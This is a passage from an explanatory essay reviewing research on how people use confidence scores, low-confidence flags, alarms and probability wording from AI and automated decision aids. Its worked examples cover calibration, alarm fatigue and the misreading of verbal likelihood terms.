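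The aid raised people's sensitivity by 0.48 when they saw the confidence score and by 0.55 when they didn't, a difference well within chance. In a third experiment, people again saw the score and also won or lost points for each answer. The gain was 0.58, and the points did not make them use the score any better.

What people could have gained is easy to calculate if their errors are independent of the aid's. When two observers share the full strength of their evidence and weigh it ideally, their joint sensitivity is

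d′ = √(d′ₚ² + d′ₐ²),

where d′ₚ is the person's sensitivity and d′ₐ the aid's. With about 2 for the person and 3 for the aid, this comes to 3.6, which corresponds to about 96% correct. In practice, people with the aid were right about 90% of the time. They would have been right 93% of the time by copying it. Bartlett and McCarley compared their results with seven models of how a person might combine the two judgements, and the nearest match in sensitivity was one in which people follow the aid at random on 93% of trials and answer for themselves on the rest. But people leaned towards the aid's answer much less than that model predicts, so they were probably doing something else that happened to be equally inefficient.

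The researchers had told participants only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, so in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), Bartlett and McCarley tried other formats, including percentages and likelihood ratios such as 39:1. These did not help either. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, they varied the aid's accuracy instead. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved discrimination, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. The vehicle operators' "somewhat confident" advice was also right 60% of the time, and people did no better with it than alone.

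### When confidence does not match correctness

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when confidence signals are misleading, unlike those described above. They gave 184 adults 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People in a pilot test got only 26% right. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI and could then revise their answer. The advice was right on ten puzzles, and it always came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

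The researchers called the advice calibrated or miscalibrated according to this scheme:

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly confident" | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
| "Slightly confident" | Miscalibrated | Calibrated |

Eight puzzles came with calibrated advice, seven with miscalibrated advice and the other five with "moderately confident" advice. People's accuracy rose after they saw the advice, by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. Fregosi and colleagues conclude that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions.

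The contrast is real, but it results partly from the definitions. Calibration measures how often advice is right at a given confidence level, so a single recommendation cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. The labels in the vehicle experiment were perfectly calibrated, yet Fregosi and colleagues' scheme would count 35 of every 100 missions as miscalibrated, because 30 combined right advice with the lower label and five combined wrong advice with the higher one. A calibrated aid is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence, so it will often give correct advice with a low score.

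The scheme also groups the puzzles by whether the confidence label matched the accuracy of the advice. In the calibrated group, all the right advice had the most persuasive label and all the wrong advice had the least persuasive one. In the miscalibrated group, the labels were reversed. If people merely agree with confident advice, they will gain on the calibrated puzzles and gain less, or lose, on the miscalibrated ones. A simple shift in response bias would produce the same result.

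The study's automation bias results for calibration and for stated confidence come from the same comparison. The measure compares how often people gave up a right first answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it, so a value below 1 means that they mostly kept it. The value was 0.14 for both calibrated and "slightly confident" advice, and 0.46 for both miscalibrated and "highly confident" advice. These figures have to match, because all the wrong advice in the calibrated group was "slightly confident" and all the wrong advice in the miscalibrated group was "highly confident".

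Wrong advice misled people more when it was presented with high confidence, and people often rejected correct advice presented with low confidence. When someone's first answer was wrong and the aid was right, the ratio of staying wrong to correcting the answer was 0.53 for "highly confident" advice and 5.96 for "slightly confident" advice. These figures may partly reflect the puzzles, because every participant saw the same advice and label on each puzzle, in the same order. Wrong "moderately confident" advice misled people less (0.07) than wrong "slightly confident" advice, though it should have misled them more if the labels alone were responsible.

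Participants also rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful, 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatches without being told. A simpler possibility is that more of the calibrated advice was labelled "highly confident", since people generally rated such advice higher (2.48 against 1.87 for "slightly confident"). Every group saw confidence labels, so the experiment cannot show whether people are better off with a confidence signal, even a good one, than with advice alone.

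Miscalibration can be studied more cleanly by keeping the advice the same and changing only the stated confidence. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared overconfident, underconfident and well-calibrated AI in two experiments. People rejected the underconfident AI's advice more often. By the paper's estimate, this made their accuracy improve less than it did with the well-calibrated AI, by 9.1 points in one experiment and 6.2 in the other. These estimates assume that the rejections caused the loss, which is plausible, but the experiments did not manipulate rejection separately.

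An aid whose confidence is always 20 points too low could, in principle, be as useful as a calibrated one. A "60%" would still mark better advice than a "50%", and a reader who knew about the error could add the 20 points back. But untrained people take the figure at face value, so calibration matters more to them than to that reader.

Overstated confidence can sometimes help for the same reason. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people made better decisions with an AI that exaggerated its confidence. The vehicle operators, for example, leaned towards "highly confident" advice less than half as far as they should have, and a stronger claim might have corrected this. But exaggeration also makes the aid's confident errors more persuasive. It would harm people who already defer too much, and people who notice it may stop believing the signal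 at all.

### The person's own confidence

People's confidence in their own answers also affects whether they accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. Each extra point on the scale cut the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point would lower that chance to about 37%. The study was small, with about 27 participants judging by its test statistics, and the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

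People who are sure of an answer should be harder to sway, provided they are more often right when they are sure. The participants do not seem to have weighed their own judgment against the AI's very well. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they got only 49.8% of the questions right. Their confidence grew when they also saw explanations of the AI's answers, but their accuracy did not improve further.

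Once people have seen an AI's advice, their confidence is no longer an independent check on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. They were slightly more confident when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty (by 0.25 points on average), and the difference between right and wrong advice was even smaller (0.14 points).

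Experts may ignore the scores. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams that each had two AI teammates. On the bonus questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

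The scores appear to have had little to do with this improvement. A researcher with trivia experience used recordings of the discussions to note the reasons players gave for revising an answer. Players cited agreement between the two AIs in 55% of revisions, their own knowledge in 35% and confidence scores in 2.2%. When they cited the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. These figures do not establish what caused the players' choices, because players may have been influenced by scores they did not mention and nobody varied the scores experimentally.

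The players had good reason to pay little attention to the scores. When they disagreed with an AI, its stated confidence was close to useless for picking the right answer. On one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI said carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other correctly said nitrogen, with 87%. Different developers had built the AIs, so their scores were not comparable. Even a score that separates right answers from wrong ones across all questions can fail on the disagreements, where people need it most.

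People also sometimes reject AI advice given with high confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations, so the content of advice can evidently outweigh its stated confidence.

### Why the experiments disagree

Li and Steyvers had participants judge the colours of moving dots with help from an AI aid. Accuracy rose by 11 points when the aid's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Most of the other experiments found no gain in accuracy. Differences in how much each signal could have helped account for much of this disagreement.

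Without a confidence signal, the best simple policy is to follow the aid always or never, whichever is more accurate. With a signal, a person can choose separately at each level of confidence. If a share wₖ of cases has confidence level k, and the aid is right on aₖ of them and the person on hₖ, the signal can add at most

Σ wₖ max(aₖ, hₖ) − max(a, h),

where a and h are the overall accuracies. For the vehicle operators this is ½(0.90) + ½(0.83) − 0.83, or 3.5 points. The table gives the corresponding figure for four tasks, on the assumption that people and aids err independently, except in the income task, where Zhang and colleagues measured both at each level.

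| Task | Person alone | Aid alone | Most the signal could add | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving dots, near-perfect signal | 55% | 66% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Uninhabited vehicles | 83% | 75% | 3.5 points | about 1 point, within chance |
| Blue and orange images | 84% | 93% | 2 points | nothing measurable |
| Incomes | 65% | 75% | 0 points | nothing measurable |

Under this rule, a signal helps only if the person is more accurate than the aid at some levels of confidence and less accurate at others. Otherwise, the person should do the same thing at every level. In the income task, the AI was better at every level. In the image task, people could have improved on the aid only when its evidence was very weak, which was true of about 15% of the images. The vehicle operators were 23 points better than the aid when it was "somewhat confident". They were only 7 points worse when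 it was "highly confident", so they had little to gain by following it then.

The rule treats all of a person's answers as equally good. Someone who knows which of her answers are unreliable can do better, with or without the signal, so the figures are not a strict upper limit on human performance. But they show that most of these experiments could not have found a large benefit, so a null result from the income task is poor evidence that confidence scores are useless in general.

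People can still use confidence signals poorly. In the image task, they would have done better by copying the aid, whether or not they saw its strength of evidence. In the moving-dots task, they achieved little more than half of the possible gain, even with a nearly perfect signal and feedback after every trial.

Experimenters also decide what "low confidence" means. The vehicle operators' low-confidence advice was still right more often than not, so the label alone never showed that a recommendation was probably wrong. In an earlier study of pilots deciding how to respond to icing, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct. *Learning to Trust* (2026) used scores that would let an ideal reader judge correctly, 97% of the time, whether the AI was right. Few real aids have scores that distinguish right from wrong answers that well, so results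 from such designs may overstate how much confidence scores help in real use.

The experiments also differed in how busy people were. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in some experiments people did better with graded warnings, such as "potentially too high" and "too high", than with a simple alarm. Those people were doing a second task at the same time. With less time to check the advice, they may have relied more on the warning to decide when checking was worthwhile. The vehicle operators had only one task and usually decided in less than half of the 25 seconds available, so they could examine most recommendations themselves.

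## How low-confidence warnings are misread

People who see low-confidence warnings may take "unsure" to mean "wrong", stop noticing warnings that appear often, or assume that advice without a warning has passed a check. All three errors can arise with the same flag. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are wrong, and a flag marks 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones:

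| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All advice | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

This is a fairly good flag. It catches 80% of the errors, and flagged advice is about 25 times as likely to be wrong as unflagged advice. Yet 70% of the flagged advice is right, because the aid gives so much more right advice than wrong. If a share b of all advice is wrong, and the flag marks a share m of the wrong advice and a share f of the right advice, then the share of flagged advice that is wrong is

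mb / [mb + f(1 − b)].

If an aid flags 80% of its wrong advice (m = 0.8) and 10% of its right advice (f = 0.1), and is wrong 5% of the time, then 30% of the advice it flags is wrong. That share would be 67% if the aid were wrong 20% of the time, and 7% if it were wrong 1% of the time. At the same m and f, a more accurate aid therefore has a larger share of its flags on right advice.

### "Unsure" read as "wrong"

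Suppose every question has two possible answers, so rejecting the advice means choosing the other one. Someone who accepts all 1,000 pieces of advice makes 50 mistakes. If she instead rejects all flagged advice, she avoids 40 of those but also rejects 95 right answers. With the ten unflagged errors she still accepts, she makes 105 mistakes, more than twice as many as if she had ignored the flags. With the aid that is wrong 20% of the time, the same policy would have cut her mistakes from 200 to 120.

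*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) studied how pilots respond to changes in the confidence of an aid that helps them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Those with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

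The reversals may help explain why there were fewer stalls. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite control movements, and a pilot may have to act before she is sure which she has. If she knows the aid's diagnosis is uncertain, she has a reason to treat her first action as provisional and watch how the aircraft responds.

Tatasciore and colleagues report that the pilots who saw changing confidence were less prone to automation bias, but that a common strategy among them was to reject all low-confidence advice, including correct advice. This is based on the pilots' own accounts, which do not show how strictly they followed the strategy.

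The rule was reasonable in that experiment because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A pilot could have done better only by identifying the advice that was right, and she had little time to do so. The same rule would be a mistake with the invented aid, whose flagged advice is right 70% of the time. A pilot who learned the rule on the first aid could easily apply it to the second, because she cannot know from the words "low confidence" alone how often the advice is wrong.

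People did not reject all low-confidence advice when it was more often right. The uninhabited-vehicle operators accepted 87% of the right advice labelled "somewhat confident". Students in the radar experiment by Spain and Bliss also adjusted their responses to the aid's level of confidence. With good images, they reported a target in an average of 18.4 of 24 trials when the aid was 75% confident that there was one, 12.5 when it was 50% confident and 8.2 when it was 25% confident. Only six of the 24 trials at the lowest level had a target, and a student who read "25%" as "no" would have reported none. These averages could hide a few people who rejected all low-confidence advice, but they make a general habit of doing so unlikely.

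Both of those experiments gave people percentages and told them after each case whether they had been right. Someone who sees an unexplained flag for the first time gets neither. In the study by Fregosi and colleagues, puzzle solvers saw confidence only in words and often rejected correct advice from a "slightly confident" aid.

A flag is more useful for deciding what to check. In the example, a user must check an average of 20 randomly chosen pieces of advice to find one error, or 87 unflagged ones, but only three or four flagged ones. If she cannot check, using her own answer makes sense only if she is right on more than 70% of flagged cases.

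### Why frequent warnings lose their effect

People who have heard many false alarms respond to the next alarm more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 2010, the operators of an oil pipeline in Michigan repeatedly ignored "critical alarms" while the pipeline spilled nearly a million gallons of crude oil into wetlands and rivers. According to a later report cited by the news site Axios, earlier false alarms had made the operators less sensitive to real ones. An accident like this shows how much harm the effect can do, but not how many alarms the operators had been right to ignore.

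Unlike a fire alarm, which is wrong whenever there is no fire, a low-confidence warning can be accurate even when the advice it flags is right. It means only that the advice belongs to a group in which errors are common. All 135 flags in the example are accurate in that sense. But a user who checks the flagged cases will find nothing wrong seven times out of ten, and each time her experience will be the same as after a false fire alarm.

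Alarm researchers distinguish between compliance, which means answering an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which means trusting its silence and attending to something else. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one used for advice. Compliance and reliance can change separately. False alarms reduce operators' compliance. Missed events reduce their reliance, so they keep checking the raw data even when no alarm sounds.

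Developers who reduce one kind of failure usually increase the other, unless they also improve the system's ability to distinguish events. The table shows how the flag in the example would perform at different thresholds with the same sensitivity (d′ of about 2.1, on the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal spread).

| Wrong advice flagged | Right advice flagged | Flagged advice that is wrong | Errors without a flag |
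|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 16 of 950 | 61% | 25 |
| 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 10 |
| 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 19% | 5 |
| 49 of 50 | 449 of 950 | 10% | 1 |

The developer must flag another 95 correct answers to catch five more errors than the original flag does. Developers often accept this trade because a missed danger usually does more harm than a needless warning. But this reasoning holds only if people respond to warnings the same way however many there are.

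In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested an alert on student pilots in two experiments, each with a different alert threshold. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for flying the aircraft, while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and they had to click on any that would pass within three miles. The alert, a coloured border or a spoken warning, correctly classified 60 of every 80 aircraft in both experiments. In the first, with 12 pilots, it made ten misses and ten false alarms. In the second, with a lower threshold, it made four misses and 16 false alarms.

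With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they tracked better and detected conflicts more accurately. The lower alert threshold reduced the share of alerts that were true only slightly, from 78% to 72%, and raised the share of silences that were safe from 71% to 82%, so the pilots could leave the traffic display alone more often. Wickens and Colcombe had also predicted that slower answers might be more accurate, since the paths of two aircraft become clearer as they approach each other. They concluded that developers are somewhat justified in accepting more false alarms.

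That conclusion depends heavily on how common conflicts were. More than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on course to come too close, a far higher rate than in real traffic. If only one in 20 had been, about 9% of the same system's alerts at the lower threshold would have been correct. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false. Their experiments show that a few extra false alarms can be worth having when most alarms are true. They also compared the two settings across separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result.

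### Override rates in medicine

Hospitals offer the largest record of people dismissing computer warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose, and the doctor can override the warning. In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Doctors commonly call the underlying problem alert fatigue.

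An override rate by itself does not show fatigue. A doctor who considers every alert and correctly dismisses nine in ten has the same rate as one who clicks through nine in ten without reading them. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers examined a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate.

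*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue* (2026) maps how information about a hospital's alerts reaches the people who add, change and remove the rules behind them. One item on the map is "ignored rule statistics (false positives)". If a hospital really does count every ignored alert as a false positive, it may remove a correct rule whose alerts tired doctors have stopped reading.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined possible causes of the fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians. With each further reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Their response to newly introduced alerts did not decline over time, so the fatigue seems to have come from too many uninformative alerts rather than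 from growing tired of alerts over the months. The study used records of ordinary practice, so visits with more reminders may also have differed in other ways.

Some alerts, known as hard stops, block the clinician until she responds, but they can't ensure that she considers her response. A team at Yale reviewed studies of hard stops, according to the trade publication HealthITAnalytics. In one study, of a mandatory form for assessing pain, many clinicians filled in the form the fastest way they could, even when this left inaccurate and contradictory records. Another study reported that clinicians accepted its hard stops well, and suggested that this was because they saw them rarely.

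### When it is reasonable to ignore a warning

Ignoring a flag can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors. Flagged advice in the example is wrong 30% of the time, so checking it saves time on average if an error takes more than about seven minutes to fix. Checking unflagged advice saves time only if an error takes nearly three hours to fix. Between those two figures, it makes sense for the user to check only the flagged advice. If an error takes less than seven minutes to fix, it makes sense to ignore the flag and accept the advice.

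The person may also have information that the software lacks. A doctor can reasonably dismiss a warning about two drugs that her patient has taken together for years under observation. If she looked into the same warning for the same patient last week, looking again has almost no chance of changing her decision, even if the warning is correct. The 30% figure applies to flagged advice in general, and her knowledge of this case can make it much higher or lower.

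It makes less sense to check flagged cases at random. A user who knows that 30% of flags fall on wrong advice might check about 30% of the flagged cases because that seems proportionate, but she would then look at only about 12 of the 40 flagged errors. If the cases look the same to her, each check is equally worthwhile, so she should check all of them or none. Checking only some makes sense only when she can tell which flags are more serious or when she runs out of time.

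Someone who chooses to skip flags because an error would do little harm can start checking them when she moves to higher-stakes work, but someone who no longer notices them cannot make that choice. This is the main harm of the cry-wolf effect, and it may stay hidden for a long time because both people behave the same way while little is at stake.

### Graded alarms

Graded alarms show how likely an event is, which helps people decide which warnings to answer first. In the example's threshold table, the strictest threshold marks 41 pieces of advice, of which 61% are wrong. If those 41 get a red flag and the other 94 of the original 135 get an amber one, about 16% of the amber advice is wrong. A user with time for only 41 checks can look at the red cases and examine 25 errors. With a single kind of flag, she would have to choose 41 of the 135 at random and would examine about 12 errors.

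Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey ran the experiments in which warnings such as "potentially too high" helped people who were doing two tasks at once. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), they report that people trusted the graded alarm more than the plain one, complied with it more and did better on both tasks. People handled alarms from either system better when they could check them against the raw data, but the extra checking hurt their other task only with the plain alarm.

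Wickens and Colcombe also gave their pilots an alert with a middle level, signaled by an amber border or the words "traffic traffic", and found no overall benefit. In their first experiment, the pilots responded faster with the graded alert when tracking was easy and slower when it was hard. They cite an earlier study by Sorkin and colleagues with nearly the opposite pattern, in which grading the alert helped people respond to it when tracking was hard.

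The counts of events in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments suggest why the pilots gained so little:

| | Plain alert true | Top-level alert true | Middle-level alert true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% |
| Second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% |

The top level, red, was hardly more reliable than the plain alert, so it gave pilots little more reason to act at once. The middle level, amber, covered only aircraft at three or four miles, on either side of the limit, and was no more accurate than chance, so pilots still had to judge the hardest cases themselves. These experiments are weak evidence against grading in general, because an extra level can help only if it separates cases that call for different responses.

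*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found that people made too little use of a highly sensitive aid and too much use of a less sensitive one. Graded warnings may also help to correct this tendency, which a simple record of reliability does not. The paper suggests that people need to know how far to trust each piece of advice as well as the aid as a whole, and proposes graded alarms to tell them. It bases this suggestion on the pattern of errors, since the experiment did not compare graded alarms with plain ones.

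### No warning read as "checked"

In the example, ten of the 865 unflagged pieces of advice are wrong. A user is right to trust unflagged advice more than she trusted the aid before it had flags, because the chance of an error has fallen from 5% to 1.2%. But she would be wrong to conclude that somebody has checked it. A flag based on the aid's own confidence usually means only that a score fell below a threshold. Unflagged advice had a higher score, which is some evidence that it is right, but the aid may have been confident and wrong.

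The mistake can cancel the benefit of a good flag. Suppose that before the flag existed, the user checked all 1,000 pieces of advice and caught half of the 50 errors, leaving 25. With the flag, she checks only the 135 marked cases and catches half of the 40 errors among them. She misses the other 20 and the ten errors without a flag, for a total of 30. She does 865 fewer checks but misses five more errors. To break even, she would have to spend some of the time she saved on more careful checks and catch 25 of the 40 flagged errors.

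Researchers do not seem to have tested this inference directly with AI flags, but they have seen related behaviour. Some cancer specialists took the absence of computer marks on a mammogram as reassurance. The uninhabited-vehicle operators rejected wrong advice less often when it was labelled "highly confident", although they were responding to a positive label rather than to a missing warning.

Experiments on news headlines offer an analogy. In the first of two online experiments in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), with 5,271 participants, people who saw warnings on some false headlines judged those headlines less accurate. But they also judged headlines without a warning more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

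In the second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would have shared about 30% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried a warning, people would have shared 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without one. At these rates, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least about a third of the false headlines carry one. The increase in sharing of false headlines without warnings probably depends on how many others carry them, so the threshold could be lower or higher.

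Pennycook and colleagues also showed mathematically that a perfectly rational reader could make this inference. If fact-checkers examine most headlines, one without a warning has probably passed. If they examine few, the missing warning means very little. The same is true of flags. If the flag in the example covered only a tenth of the advice, it would mark about four of the 50 errors, and 4.7% of the unflagged advice would be wrong, almost the same as the 5% for the aid as a whole. Unflagged advice would look the same to the user whether the flag covered all of the advice or only a tenth.

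In the second experiment, one group also saw some true headlines labeled as true. For this group, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, presumably because people no longer assumed that an unlabeled headline had passed a check. This suggests that people misread a missing label because they do not know what it means.

The effect does not always appear. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Clayton, Blair and colleagues labelled some headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" and found no change in how accurate people thought the unlabelled headlines were. The effect in the larger experiments was small enough that a smaller experiment could miss it. Headlines are also a loose analogy for advice from an aid. People often have political reasons to believe or doubt a headline, and they know that fact-checkers cannot read everything, whereas an aid can score every answer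 it gives. People could therefore be more inclined to trust an aid's answers when they carry no warning, and have better reason to do so.

### Notices that never change

Many chatbots display a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer. The notice is true and may correct a user who thinks the system cannot be wrong. But it is the same for right and wrong answers, so, like the constant 75% signal, it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. In the example, a user who took the notice seriously would have to check all 1,000 pieces of advice to reach the 50 errors, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute each. By checking only the flagged advice, she could reach 40 of the errors in two and a quarter hours.

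A constant notice can at most make people more cautious in general. Clayton and colleagues tested something similar by giving some participants a general warning about misleading news before they rated any headlines. The warning reduced belief in both false and true headlines, probably because it changed response bias, with little or no gain in sensitivity.

Tests with language models have had similar results. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school admission test or estimate quantities in pictures. They answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others with one of two other aids to judgement, such as highlights on uncertain passages. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's ability to follow the model when it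 was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some conditions, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

Whether more caution helps depends on whether people were trusting the AI too much or too little. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants accepted almost any answer about obscure film details, so a notice that made them hesitate would probably have helped them. In the datasets Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with an aid already kept their own answer too often. If a notice made them even warier of the aid, they would lose more right answers than they gained. A developer who adds the same notice to every answer cannot reach the first group without also affecting the second.

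## Percentages, words and chatbot hedges

Unlike a standing notice, a percentage or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." can change from one answer to the next. It helps only if readers roughly understand its intended meaning. They can misjudge both what a percentage refers to and how much doubt a word expresses.

### What a percentage refers to

Suppose an aid shows "70%" beside a recommendation. If the aid is calibrated, 70% of its recommendations with that score are right. A reader may instead take the figure for the aid's overall accuracy, or for a measurement of this one case. If she takes it for a measurement of this case, she sees no reason to adjust it when she knows something about the case that the aid does not.

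These mistakes reduce accuracy. Suppose an aid shows 95% confidence on 800 of 1,000 cases and 70% on the other 200, and both figures are accurate, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A person who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of case should follow the aid at 95% and keep her own answer at 70%, which gets 920 cases right. If she has heard that the aid is "90% accurate" and applies that figure to every case, she always follows it and gets 900 right. If she first sees a score of 70%, mistakes it for the aid's overall accuracy and ignores the aid from then on, she gets 800 right. Zhang and colleagues' wording, "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people, helps prevent this confusion.

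Readers also need to know what a percentage refers to. In Spain and Bliss's radar experiment, "25%" was the chance that a target was present, so it was fairly strong evidence that there was none. Someone who took it for the aid's confidence in its answer would have treated it as weak evidence. On a pathologist's screen, "60%" could be the share of tumour cells in an image or the chance that the sample is malignant.

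Weather forecasts cause similar confusion. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc studied forecasts that gave a range of likely values for a temperature. Some readers mistook the range for the day's high and low, and so missed that it expressed uncertainty. People still made better decisions with probabilities than with a single predicted value.

Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs $5,000. A manager should then salt whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. A forecast low of 1°C doesn't give her enough information to decide, but "30% chance of freezing" does. That wording is also harder to misread than a range of temperatures, because it names the event and doesn't look like a forecast of the temperature itself.

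### Probability and confidence in the estimate

"Low confidence" can mean that a statement is probably false or that the speaker has little evidence for it. US intelligence analysts keep these meanings apart. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, words such as "likely" express the chance of an event, while "high", "moderate" and "low confidence" express how well the evidence supports the analyst's judgement. An analyst might write that a coup is unlikely and add that she has low confidence in this because it depends on one source. A hurried reader could take her to mean that a coup is quite likely after all. To avoid such confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence.

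An aid that has been right on 7 of 10 similar cases and one that has been right on 700 of 1,000 can both report 70%. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone and must decide at once should follow either aid. But if each aid is then wrong three times in a row, the shorter record falls to 54% while the longer one stays at about 70%. If she can wait, a second opinion or a few more cases could therefore change her mind about the aid with the shorter record, but they are much less likely to change it about the other.

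The confidence signals of most decision aids are probabilities in the analysts' sense, because they show how likely the advice is to be right. They seldom show how much evidence that estimate is based on. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, distinguishes between uncertainty caused by the model and uncertainty caused by the data. They think even this distinction may be too broad to help with a decision, and suggest naming the problem and its source, such as an incomplete text or a corrupt image. Users would then know what to check, which they can't learn from a percentage.

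### How readers understand "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns numerical ranges to its probability words. For example, "likely" means a chance above 66%, and "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed 223 people from a university community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence.

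One group saw only the sentences. Another group read the official definitions first and could reopen them at any time. The table shows how many people gave a range that was entirely inside or entirely outside the official one.

| Phrase | Inside, without definitions | Inside, with definitions | Outside, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" (above 90%) | 3% | 6% | 27% |
| "Likely" (above 66%) | 8% | 16% | 13% |
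| "Unlikely" (below 33%) | 9% | 24% | 16% |
| "Very unlikely" (below 10%) | 5% | 8% | 52% |

Counting only ranges that fall entirely inside the official one exaggerates the problem, because it excludes someone who thought that "very likely" covered 85% to 99%. The last column is stronger evidence of misreading, because about half the readers thought that "very unlikely" could not mean less than 10%, even with the definitions one click away. Some sentences contained a confusing double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", but this probably had little effect, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

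Later research extended the result well beyond one American university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some of this is unavoidable with extreme phrases because nobody can answer above 100%, so when readers disagree about "very likely", their average will fall well below that.

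The survey also tested the simple remedy of printing the range beside the phrase each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". People's estimates then matched the official meanings better, varied less and differed less between languages. A separate table of definitions helps less, perhaps because readers have to stop and consult it. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) points out that readers often ignore such guidelines. But the survey asked for numbers, so participants could do well by repeating the number they had just read. It did not test whether people who see the number make better decisions.

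Another remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Budescu describes cut-offs that the researchers based on American participants' everyday usage and then tested on British and Australian participants. About 40% of estimates fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most estimates still fell outside the new definitions because no single definition can fit readers who disagree about what a word means. Organisations also define the words differently. Directive 203 uses "very likely" for chances of 80% to 95%, so an 85% chance is "very likely" in an intelligence report but only "likely" in a climate report.

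A decision aid that used such words without numbers would have the same problem. Suppose its developer used "very likely right" for advice that is right 95% of the time, but a user who is right 80% of the time on her own took the phrase to mean 75%. She would keep her own answer when she disagreed with the aid, even though the aid's answer was more likely to be right.

### What users infer from a chatbot's answer

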